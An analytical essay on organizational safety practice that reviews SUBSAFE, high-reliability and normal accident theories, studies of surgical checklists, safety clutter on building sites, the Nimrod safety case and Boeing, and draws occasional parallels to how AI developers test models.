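Much else changed in those years. Nuclear submarines replaced diesel-electric ones. The Naval Submarine League's historical count includes 448 diesel-electric submarines and 191 nuclear ones. By 2000 the fleet was also shrinking, so fewer submarines were at risk. In addition, several early losses in Perch Base's *U.S. Submarines Lost Since the 1900 Founding of U.S. Navy Submarine Force* (2015) followed collisions or a grounding, which SUBSAFE is not meant to prevent.

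A single accident is better evidence than the totals. In January 2005 USS San Francisco, then 26 years old, hit an underwater mountain head-on. One crew member died and the bow was wrecked, but the submarine did not flood. Its emergency ballast system worked, and it surfaced and returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE certifies only a submarine's ability to keep water out and get back to the surface, and Thresher had failed at both.

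### High reliability and normal accidents

In the 1980s and 1990s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte, Karl Weick and others studied organizations that run hazardous operations for long periods with few disasters, including aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They found that these "high-reliability organizations" combined strict procedure with local discretion. An aircraft carrier has a rigid chain of command, yet its lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Constant training gives the crew shared responses, so people can act alone without causing confusion. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later used the phrase "deference to expertise" for letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. On this account, a large organization can keep this habit of a small founding team if it trains people to use it and authorizes them to do so.

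The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to respond. Perrow argued that extra safeguards can make such a system worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for added safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. If he was right, a company that responds to every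 scare with another layer of review may be adding to its risk.

Dulac and colleagues rejected both theories as too simple. They argued that high-reliability researchers had studied fairly simple systems with plenty of slack. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart so that they have time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. Safety was also a main purpose of most of the organizations studied, whereas a company exists to do something else. The staff of those organizations knew almost everything technical about their work, which was never true of people working on the Space Shuttle. It is even less true of people working on frontier AI models, who run tests partly to find out what the models can do.

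Some critics of Perrow object that he considered only redundancy, meaning backup parts and duplicate checks. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, seems to support these critics because it succeeded even though a submerged nuclear submarine is complex and leaves little time to correct a mistake. Perrow's defenders could reply that the program succeeded by limiting itself to flooding, a well-understood danger with clear physical tests.

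Dulac and colleagues recommend Leveson's approach, which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organization, and the regulators above it, must enforce limits on the level below and get accurate information back. They list several organizations where analysts have applied the method, which shows that it is practical but not that it prevents accidents. Their model of the Columbia accident clarifies what a fixed rule could add to good intentions. In the model, budget cuts and launch pressure reduce safety work. Because no accident follows for some time, the cuts look harmless and managers make more. One remedy they suggest is for someone outside the program to enforce its safety standards, so that managers under pressure cannot lower them.

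## Do checklists and standard procedures improve safety?

Submarine accidents are too rare to show how much a safety program achieves. Surgery offers better evidence, because surgeons perform hundreds of millions of operations a year and hospitals count the deaths. Researchers have repeatedly tested surgical checklists, one of the simplest formal safety processes, with conflicting results. Surgical teams that use a checklist properly seem to harm fewer patients. But when the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, pushed every hospital to adopt one, the hospitals reported almost perfect compliance and deaths did not clearly fall.

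### The eight-hospital study

The Surgical Safety Checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO) has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items catch particular mistakes, such as operating on the wrong part of the body or leaving a sponge inside the patient. Others make people talk to each other. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anesthesia staff and nurses go over their concerns about the case.

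Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Conditions were unusually favorable because each hospital had a local colleague leading the project and the support of its management, and staff adapted the checklist to the way they worked. The study also had no control group, so anything else that changed during those months could have contributed to the improvement. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit this problem. People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results did not depend on whether an observer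 was in the operating room, but staff without an observer may still have known about the study.

Results from individual hospitals suggest how the checklist might work. At one hospital in a lower-income country, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This fall is easy to explain, because timely antibiotics prevent infections. At one hospital in a high-income country, teams already carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new conversations among staff may have helped, since none of the eight hospitals had previously held formal team briefings, but the hospital may instead have improved for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

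### A randomized trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), used a stronger design, called a stepped-wedge trial, at two Norwegian hospitals. They drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist, three to four weeks apart. For part of the trial some specialties had the checklist and others didn't, which helps to separate its effect from any general improvement over time.

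Complications fell from 19.9% of operations without the checklist to 11.5% with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

The 11.5% covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist, and leaves out about a quarter of the operations performed after the checklist was introduced. This exclusion was one point of dispute in a 2019 debate in the medical journal BMJ, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* The surgeons David Urbach and Justin Dimick objected to the exclusion, while Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had helped design the checklist, defended the evidence for it. Leaving out incomplete cases can mislead, because a team may skip a checklist when a patient is in immediate danger. Here it made little difference, since complications fell by 7.5 percentage points with every operation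 included and by 8.4 without the incomplete cases.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, raised another problem, which is that the mix of operations differed before and after the change. Orthopedic surgery, for example, made up 33% of the operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it. When Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and type of anesthesia, the estimated effect hardly changed. But the trial randomized only five specialties, so one unusual department could have strongly influenced the result.

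The same review describes a trial in India that randomly assigned 700 individual patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Fewer patients died with the checklist, but the total complication rate was no lower, roughly the reverse of the Norwegian result. According to the summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, several of the 25 studies also found fewer deaths but no fewer complications. This makes it harder to explain how the checklist might save lives.

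### What the Ontario study rules out

In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 hospitals, all of which had adopted a checklist by September 2010. It compared the three months before adoption with three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

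That does not mean the checklist had no effect. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The interval is, roughly, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Applying its two ends to Ontario's starting risk of 0.71% shows what is at stake:

| Effect on the odds of death | Resulting risk of death | Deaths per 100,000 operations |
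|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (most favorable end of the interval) | 0.57% | About 140 fewer |
| 0.91 (best estimate) | 0.65% | About 60 fewer |
| 1.03 (least favorable end) | 0.73% | About 20 more |
| 0.53 (the effect in the eight-hospital study) | 0.38% | About 330 fewer |

The Ontario data therefore rule out anything close to a halving of deaths, but not a reduction of 140 deaths per 100,000 operations, which would be a large benefit from a few minutes of conversation. A modest effect on a rare event is hard to detect even in a very large study. By the standard formula, a study would need about 260,000 operations before adoption and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% fall from Ontario's starting risk, and Ontario had fewer than half that number.

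The interval allows only for chance. The Ontario study, like the eight-hospital study, had no control group, so some other change could have affected the result. But surgical death rates tend to fall over time anyway, which would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

In the BMJ debate, Haynes and Gawande objected that three months was too soon to judge and that most of the operations were outpatient procedures, in which few patients die. About a fifth were on the eyes. Urbach and colleagues had partly addressed both points. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the risk of death went from 1.71% to 1.58%, also not a significant change, and comparisons over longer periods gave similar results.

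### Reported use and real use

The Ontario result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how well the teams used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. A hospital coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted the figures (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist).

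Other hospitals give reasons for doubt. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital whose teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Haynes and Gawande said that England's health service had required the checklist without helping hospitals introduce it, which led to very high rates of documentation but patchy clinically meaningful use. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit of a neurosurgical center in Nepal, found that staff had left the checklist blank in 38% of emergency operations and had marked the surgical site in only 20%.

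An audit of checklist forms can't show whether a team that filled in every box also stopped to listen. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, describes research on how teams actually complete the checklist as scarce. A later review, *Beyond compliance* (2025), examined how often and how fully teams complete it. All 13 studies it included were observational.

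Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients whose teams didn't probably overstates its benefit. At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death with a fully completed checklist were 0.23 times what they had been before its introduction, compared with 1.16 times for a partly completed checklist and 1.57 times for none. But a patient whose team ignores the checklist should be no worse off than a patient treated before it existed, so teams probably skipped it for patients who were already more likely to die.

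One way to test whether using the checklist more faithfully helps patients is to improve how teams use it and see whether patients do better. AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* describes how researchers redesigned and reintroduced the checklist at two academic hospitals. Teams completed more of the items and carried them out more faithfully, and an exploratory analysis suggested fewer serious complications. A larger test, with hospitals chosen at random, would provide better evidence about the effect of fidelity than another count of completed forms.

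### Volunteers and mandates

Hospitals in South Carolina could choose to join a twelve-part program to introduce the checklist. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2017) describes how each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Hospitals also received coaching and team training, and they supported one another.

*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), an evaluation led by Haynes, compared the 14 hospitals that had completed the program by December 2013 with 44 others in the state. The risk of death within 30 days after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals. At the others it went from 3.50% to 3.71%, not a significant change. The researchers compared the changes in the two groups (a difference-in-differences analysis) and estimated that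 the program's hospitals did 22% better. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the program started.

Because this method compares each group with its own past, it accounts for the possibility that safer hospitals volunteered, but it can't fully account for the possibility that improving hospitals did. Finishing a twelve-part program takes capable managers and cooperative surgeons, and a hospital with both might have improved anyway. The evaluation also grouped hospitals by whether they had finished by the end of 2013, so a hospital that ran into trouble and dropped out would have been counted with those that didn't finish. Urbach and Dimick pointed out that introducing checklists had no overall effect on deaths across the state. Haynes and Gawande accepted that teams able to improve are the most likely to use a checklist well, but replied that even highly motivated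 teams need tools.

The same difficulty arises when companies voluntarily seek a safety certificate or publish a safety policy. Certified companies may have fewer accidents because safer companies are more likely to apply. Comparing each company's record before and after certification removes preexisting differences between companies, but a new chief executive who cares about safety might both seek the certificate and reduce accidents in other ways.

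Results from Scotland suggest that checklists can work under mandates as well as for volunteers. Scotland made the checklist mandatory and gave hospitals careful support. Haynes and Gawande reported that deaths after inpatient surgery there fell 39% during a national patient-safety program that emphasized the checklist. Patients admitted without surgery saw no such change, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was only one element of the program.

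Ontario's early adopters also fit poorly with that conclusion. Urbach and colleagues reasoned that hospitals that started earlier than most were probably more enthusiastic, yet their patients did no better. The province did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational program. The quality of this support may have varied a great deal, since an educational program could mean months of coaching or a single lecture.

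So support and local leadership probably matter more than whether adoption is voluntary. After the South Carolina results came out, Medical Xpress (2017) quoted Gawande's warning that checklists won't reduce deaths "if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box". That may well be right, but it makes the claim that checklists reduce deaths hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on teams not using them properly. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to measure how teams use the checklist before they know what happened to the patients.

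### Michigan and its English copy

Intensive care has a similar history. Doctors often give drugs to very sick patients through a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported results from a program in Michigan to prevent these infections. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes their main finding. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a drop of about 80%. (A patient who has a catheter for five days counts as five catheter-days.)

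More than 100 intensive care units took part in the Michigan program, and many people credited its success to a simple checklist. The sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues disagreed when they re-examined the program in 2011. According to *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*, they attributed the success to a complex social intervention that depended heavily on its setting. They also argued that a program's original plan can show only how its designers expected it to work. Programs almost never go as planned, so researchers need to go back to the data and interview the people who took part.

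Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success in a program called Matching Michigan. Infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025), although units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections even if its patients are no safer.

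*Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), based on visits to 19 English units, gives a further reason to doubt that the program caused the whole fall. Two of the units were not taking part, yet their staff knew and widely used the same practices for preventing infections. In all the units the researchers observed, staff disinfected patients' skin and consistently washed their hands well. The researchers classed 11 of the 17 participating units as "Low Impact". In those units, the main or only response to the program was to set up a system for collecting infection data.

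This is weak evidence against the practices themselves, because English doctors and nurses may already have gained much of the benefit by adopting them before the program arrived. A report that counted only the fall in infections during the program would have credited the program for work that others were already doing. AI developers could have the same problem with a new safety framework. If engineers already run most of the tests it requires, a good record afterwards is little evidence that the framework improved safety.

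### Starting risk

Patients have more to gain from a checklist where care is more dangerous to begin with. In the eight-hospital study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the hospitals in lower-income countries. At those in high-income countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the review of 25 studies, complications fell in places with few resources, but the checklist did not seem to be effective in developed countries.

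Starting risk probably explains part of the gap between the first study and Ontario, where the risk of death was only 0.71%. It can't explain everything, because Norway and South Carolina are rich too. Lower-income countries, where checklists seem most promising, still lack good evidence about what prevents deaths after surgery. Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi (2026) reviewed randomized trials in these countries in *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries* and described evidence-based interventions as limited.

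Checklists can also help in a rich hospital if they address a part of care that existing procedures miss. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (2020) describes a trial at a Norwegian hospital that already had to use the WHO checklist. Researchers added checklists for the periods before and after surgery, introducing them to departments in an order that was not random. According to HCPLive, using the combined checklists led to fewer complications, emergency reoperations and readmissions, but no change in deaths. This suggests that a new procedure doesn't always merely add clutter.

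### From operating rooms to new technology

Surgeons know most of what can go wrong in a routine operation and what to do about it. The WHO checklist helped surgical teams reliably do what they already knew they should, such as giving antibiotics to prevent infections. People who test a new kind of AI model can't list all its hazards in advance, so a completed checklist shows only that they looked for the hazards they had thought of. NASA's staff had the same problem when they reviewed the Shuttle's O-rings.

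However, much of the work at an AI company is routine, and the medical evidence applies more directly to that work. Somebody has to check that only authorized staff can copy a model, that testers examined the version that will go on sale, and that engineers fixed the faults the last test exposed. Under production pressure, people forget steps like these for the same reasons surgical teams forget to give antibiotics.

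Surgical teams also get feedback that developers of new technology lack. Haynes and colleagues could count deaths within 30 days of an operation, but even 200,000 operations in Ontario were too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none. A company that releases ten models a year can't learn from its accident rate whether its procedures prevent catastrophes. It can easily count completed procedures, but Ontario's hospitals had nearly perfect completion rates and no clear improvement in patient outcomes.

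The conversations that the checklist requires may carry over to other settings better than its individual items. A nurse who has just given her name and described a concern may find it easier to speak up about a problem nobody predicted. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the BMJ debate, Haynes and Gawande reported that communication improved by 12% at the South Carolina hospitals that completed the program, and that larger improvements in teamwork went with larger falls in deaths. Good managers could have produced both the better teamwork and the fall in deaths. Even so, asking each specialist to state a concern before a launch takes little effort.

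## When does formal safety work become box-ticking?

Formal safety work becomes box-ticking when people value the record of it more than its effect on safety. Researchers who study safety bureaucracy think a procedure with no clear benefit, like the surgical checklists in Ontario, can survive because it serves another purpose, such as satisfying a client, protecting a manager from blame or reassuring everyone involved. Their field studies describe this convincingly on construction sites. They have much weaker evidence that useless paperwork causes accidents, and almost none about what happens to injuries when a company gets rid of it.

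### How safety became bureaucratic

In *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014), Sidney Dekker, who founded a safety research lab at Griffith University in Australia, argued that safety had become steadily more bureaucratic since the 1970s. One cause was regulation. Another was liability and insurance arrangements, which gave companies a reason to document their precautions. Companies also contracted work out and used paperwork to supervise the contractors, while new technology let them monitor workers and store the data. A growing company is likely to face all of these pressures, because it attracts regulators, has more to lose in court, hires contractors and buys software to monitor workers.

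Dekker credited bureaucracy with reducing harm and bringing standardization, transparency and control. In *Employees* (2014), an article for safety professionals, he added that rules save time and make clear who is responsible for what. But he objected to its later stages, when each new initiative prevents less harm than the last and the side effects start to matter.

Dekker listed many side effects of formal safety work. Officials become petty, and some turn the rules into a business of their own. Staff play "numbers games", such as reclassifying injuries to keep the official count low. Departments unintentionally keep information from one another, as they did at NASA, and the organization gets worse at anticipating events that its forms don't cover. Workers lose freedom and creativity, and innovation suffers. Some rules also create new dangers. In Dekker's example, a wildlife surveyor in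 Australia risked heatstroke because the rules required a hard hat and long sleeves buttoned at the wrist, even in treeless fields.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Drew Rae and David Provan, two of Dekker's colleagues, defined safety work as activities whose primary purpose is managing safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury (*Safety work versus the safety of work*, 2019). They argued that safety work is mainly a performance, which may prevent injuries but also serves other purposes.

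Their paper divides safety work into four kinds, which the hostile blog post *Smoke screen safety* summarizes. Social safety work affirms that the organization values safety, as when a factory's chief executive gives a speech about it. Demonstrated safety work proves this to outsiders, for example through a file for a client's auditor. Administrative safety work sets rules, such as those in a rulebook, and follows them. Physical safety work changes the workplace, for example by fitting a guard to a saw, and is the only kind that protects a worker who ignores the others.

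Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied how safety staff spend their time. The staff concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and their organizations made it hard for them to make physical changes. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. This is a problem for the view that growth professionalizes safety culture, because a company that doubles its safety department may mostly get more documents unless it also gives the department power over equipment and schedules.

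Meyer and Rowan, the sociologists who described decoupling, attributed this kind of gap to an organization's need for outside approval. The organization adopts the structures outsiders regard as proper, but following them strictly would often interfere with the work, so managers let practice diverge from them and avoid looking too closely. This doesn't require anyone to lie, since the safety manager can sincerely believe in the procedure while the crew sincerely believes it has nothing to do with them.

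The accounting scholar Michael Power called audits "rituals of verification." He argued that auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organization's system for controlling it. The organization then builds a system that is easy to audit, and a clean report reassures managers, clients and regulators whether or not the work has become safer.

One contractor in the Australian construction industry, interviewed for *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), said his company had faced nine audits in 20 days. Another contractor had four or five external auditors a year, each with a different idea of what a safety system should contain, so the company was constantly rewriting its system to satisfy them.

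### How clutter builds up

Rae, Provan and their colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) call the 2018 work the foundational study but describe it as mainly theoretical. It explains how clutter accumulates but gives little guidance on identifying it in a particular activity. Lim and colleagues group it with studies that may not give the full picture because they consulted frontline workers or looked at a single organization.

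The 2018 study describes three mechanisms:

- **Duplication** means doing several activities that serve the same function. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that Australian builders' written work plans had grown to 60 or 90 pages, which nobody read. Companies then added a short card covering the same hazards and kept the plans.
- **Generalization** means applying a rule outside the setting that justified it, as when office staff have to follow the same safety rules as crews doing dangerous work in the field.
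- **Over-specification** means writing down far more detail than a task needs. On the podcast The Safety of Work, Provan recalled a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable product that any supermarket sells.

All three would matter less if organizations removed rules as readily as they add them. Rae and colleagues observed that adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and that there are many more occasions for adding. An accident, an audit or a new client can prompt a new rule, but hardly anything prompts a manager to ask which rules are no longer useful.

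Fear of blame explains much of why useless paperwork survives. A manager who deletes a useless form may have to defend that decision after an unrelated accident, while one who adds a useless form faces almost no consequences. One Australian regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies keep old policies because they fear having to defend removing them. Companies also keep rules because they don't know which ones work. Dekker quotes the aviation researcher René Amalberti, who observed in 2001 that his industry was producing more than 200 new policies and rules a year while its accident rate stayed flat. The industry didn't clean up its old rules because nobody knew which ones kept aircraft safe.

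A company can accumulate unnecessary safety rules even if each one made sense when it was introduced. One construction firm used a form to track employees' car journeys. It later installed equipment that showed each vehicle's location in real time, but still required the form.

### What people on building sites call clutter

Raheemy and colleagues tried to make clutter easier to recognize. They held three full-day discussions with a panel of 29 construction safety professionals. One researcher also spent about 200 hours at 11 active building sites, following 26 people through full shifts and asking them about each safety activity as it happened.

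They concluded that "clutter" describes the way people carry out an activity, so a useful meeting can contain a useless half hour. (Adler and Borys made a similar point when they distinguished enabling from coercive procedures by their design.) They sorted clutter into eleven types in four families:

| Family | Types | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| **Excessive** | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | A work permit needs signatures from four departments, though only one has relevant oversight. |
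| **Irrelevant** | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | Someone receives a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, because management wants high numbers. |
| **Inaccessible** | Unreachable, noisy, buried | A company stores the lessons of past incidents in quarterly files, where a search returns hundreds of results. |
| **Invalid** | Incorrect, obsolete | New workers get training for tasks that are no longer part of the job. |

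Better design could fix the first three families, but the researchers thought organizations should remove invalid clutter. The dead-end type comes closest to box-ticking because people do the work and file the result but never use it.

The study does not estimate how common any of this is. The researchers chose sites for variety, and the panel came from member organizations of the research alliance that paid for the study. Lim and colleagues at RMIT interviewed 18 people and found a similar pattern, with nine attributes of clutter in three groups. Their panel was more varied, with unions and regulators as well as contractors, but the sponsors included large building firms, which stand to save money from less paperwork.

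### The Nimrod safety case

Most clutter wastes time on small hazards. Britain's Nimrod aircraft shows how a major safety analysis can become a paper exercise.

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft already had a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use). *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the defense company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, and that another company, QinetiQ, had an independent role.

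The Nimrod safety case seems to fit the arrangement that supporters of the professionalization view recommend, with specialists, a written analysis and an outside check. It took four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and the consultancy fees for its second phase exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer the government appointed to investigate, nevertheless called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, including the risk of a catastrophic fire.

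Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who were sure the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't, so they only had to write up their conclusion. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about the Shuttle's O-rings. The Nimrod's record was also less reassuring than it looked, because part of it predated modifications to the aircraft, including those for in-flight refueling.

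The finished safety case may have been worse than nothing. It gave people a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing the aircraft's safety. Without it, an officer who worried about fire could at least have pointed out that nobody had done the analysis. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call it "probative blindness" when safety activities provide assurance that the facts don't justify.

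Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risks and prevented its loss. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but it implies that the Ministry of Defence needed better formal analysis, not less of it. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he also saw problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases, so the fault went beyond one careless team.

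### Does clutter cause accidents?

Much of the research on clutter records opinions. For example, *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (Halligan, Janes and Conner, 2023) surveyed healthcare staff in Britain and Australia, who often named paperwork and duplicated tasks as low-value. Staff know whether anyone reads a form and whether they filled it in before or after the job, but they can't easily tell whether a tedious step prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 20 years. The doctors in Schein's example were right that washing their hands took time, but it still prevents infections.

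Critics sometimes treat expert opinion as proof that formal safety work is ineffective. Dekker cites a study in which an expert panel rated construction safety measures and put written policies, recordkeeping and emergency planning near the bottom. He concluded that having them "makes no real safety difference". But the ratings are informed guesses about effectiveness, so they can't establish that.

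In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) asked whether safety bureaucracy contributes to disasters. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which lower rates of reported incidents went with higher death rates. The correlation was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is a good reason to distrust low injury counts, but neither rate measures paperwork. Workers may hide injuries because they fear their boss, even in a firm with hardly any procedures.

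Dekker and Pitzer also cite a 2008 warning inside BP that the company had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively. Two years later, its Macondo well blew out and 11 people died. The sequence is suggestive, but many companies with too many processes never have a blowout. The review also drew on parts of the literature selected for suggesting that safety practices could backfire, so it can't show where the evidence as a whole points. Dekker and Pitzer conclude cautiously that these practices "could be partly responsible".

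Clutter more plausibly does harm by using up time. One person at an Australian contractor told Lim and colleagues that in some weeks administration took about 70% of his time, leaving 30% for seeing what was happening on site. Raheemy and colleagues base their case on this loss of capacity. They did not test whether clutter leads to serious injuries or claim that removing it would prevent them. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) described a wider problem in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complaining that people in their field had "stopped competing empirically" and were fighting each other with keynotes and editorials.

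### What happened when companies removed it

*Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) reports a field trial of "Take 5" cards, on which construction workers tick off general precautions and list hazards before starting a task. The trial took place on an infrastructure project with 30 to 40 workers on site each day. After three months of observation, site managers enforced use of the cards for two weeks, then made them optional, then banned them, then made them optional again. Workers went from completing about 100 cards a month to about 100 a day during enforcement, and officially completed none during the ban.

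Throughout the trial a researcher recorded signs of care, such as whether workers checked their equipment, paid attention to their surroundings and looked out for each other. None differed between the phases. Workers sometimes changed their plans after seeing the site or talking to a colleague, but the researchers never saw anyone do so because of a card. Most workers filled the cards in before they reached the work area, and one had completed a whole booklet in advance. When asked, workers often said the cards might help somebody else, such as a novice or a person doing riskier work, but people doing that riskier work also said the cards might help others.

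During the ban on the cards, one crew about to do a risky job they had never done before filled them in anyway to "cover their ass". The researchers called this a social defense, a ritual that calms anxiety and may later deflect blame. On another day during the ban, heavy pipes fell from a crane while the same crew was working, and managers told them to start filling in cards again. We can't tell from this one accident whether the ban caused it.

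The trial is better evidence than interviews because the researchers could compare the same workers with and without the cards. But it covered only one site, and the person recording the behavior knew which phase was under way. It was also too small to detect minor effects and did not measure injuries. The result does not count against every checklist, because a Take 5 card has the same general questions for every task, while a surgical checklist names specific steps in one kind of work.

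Logan Water, a utility in Queensland, went further and removed procedures for good. It began with routine renewal work, in partnership with its main contractor, Downer, and researchers from Griffith University. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports estimated savings of 20% on site supervision and 5% on total construction costs, along with clearer communication about safety. In a second trial, the partners examined five common controls. They decided to abandon their version of the pre-task card and to cut generic material from inductions and daily meetings. They kept work permits, though they strongly associated permits with clutter. New or complex projects stayed under the traditional system.

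This is the partners' own account, and it includes no injury figures to support their assurance that the new approach won't compromise safety. Figures might not have helped much. Workers on Logan Water's projects put in up to 600,000 hours a year, or about 300 full-time jobs. If four in every 100,000 workers died each year, the projects would average one death about every 80 years. The utility could double that risk without anyone noticing for decades. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has properly tested the effects of removing supposed clutter, and that companies may cut something protective by mistake. The Colorado group plans field experiments on this, according to the Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety*.

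### Leveson's reply

Dekker belongs to a wider movement that *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020), a critique in the journal *Safety Science*, calls the "New View". The movement's members think safety work should aim for more than an absence of accidents and injuries. One of them, Erik Hollnagel, contrasted conventional accident prevention, which he called "Safety-I", with "Safety-II", which studies how people adapt so that work usually goes right.

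Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who has written about SUBSAFE, replied in *Safety III* (2020) that hardly anyone practices Safety-I and accused Hollnagel of inventing a straw man. For instance, he had written that accident analysis assumes designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. In 40 years, Leveson had never met an engineer who believed that, and engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". She also rejected his claim that preventing accidents competes with productivity, since accidents are expensive and people work more efficiently when a slip can't cause a tragedy. She called Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it depends on skilled operators to cope with hazards that engineers could have designed out.

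Leveson replied only to Hollnagel's two books, not to Dekker or the clutter studies, and the alternative she recommends includes methods she developed. Her description of good engineering could also be accurate even if a great deal of practice is bad. The Nimrod safety case, for example, came from aerospace and defense, the industries where she says the best methods developed, although she adds that those methods are used mainly in the United States.

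She argues that workplace safety and product safety are almost entirely different fields, and this is her most useful point for judging the clutter research. An experienced construction crew can see most of the hazards around it and has met them many times, so removing a generic safety card may do little harm. The crew of XV230 could not see the fire risk in their aircraft and depended on somebody else's analysis. People who use a new AI model are in a similar position, so evidence from building sites gives its developer little reason to cut pre-release tests.

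## What went wrong with safety at Boeing?

Boeing kept its formal safety process while it developed the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. Employees wrote hazard assessments, held design reviews and documented the danger behind both crashes, but nobody with authority over the design acted on it in time. The case tests whether commercial priorities can erode a mature engineering culture while its procedures stay in place. An influx of new staff is not the obvious explanation, since Boeing was about a century old. Strong evidence shows that money and deadlines shaped particular decisions about the MAX, but the popular claim that a merger ruined Boeing's culture rests mainly on recollection.

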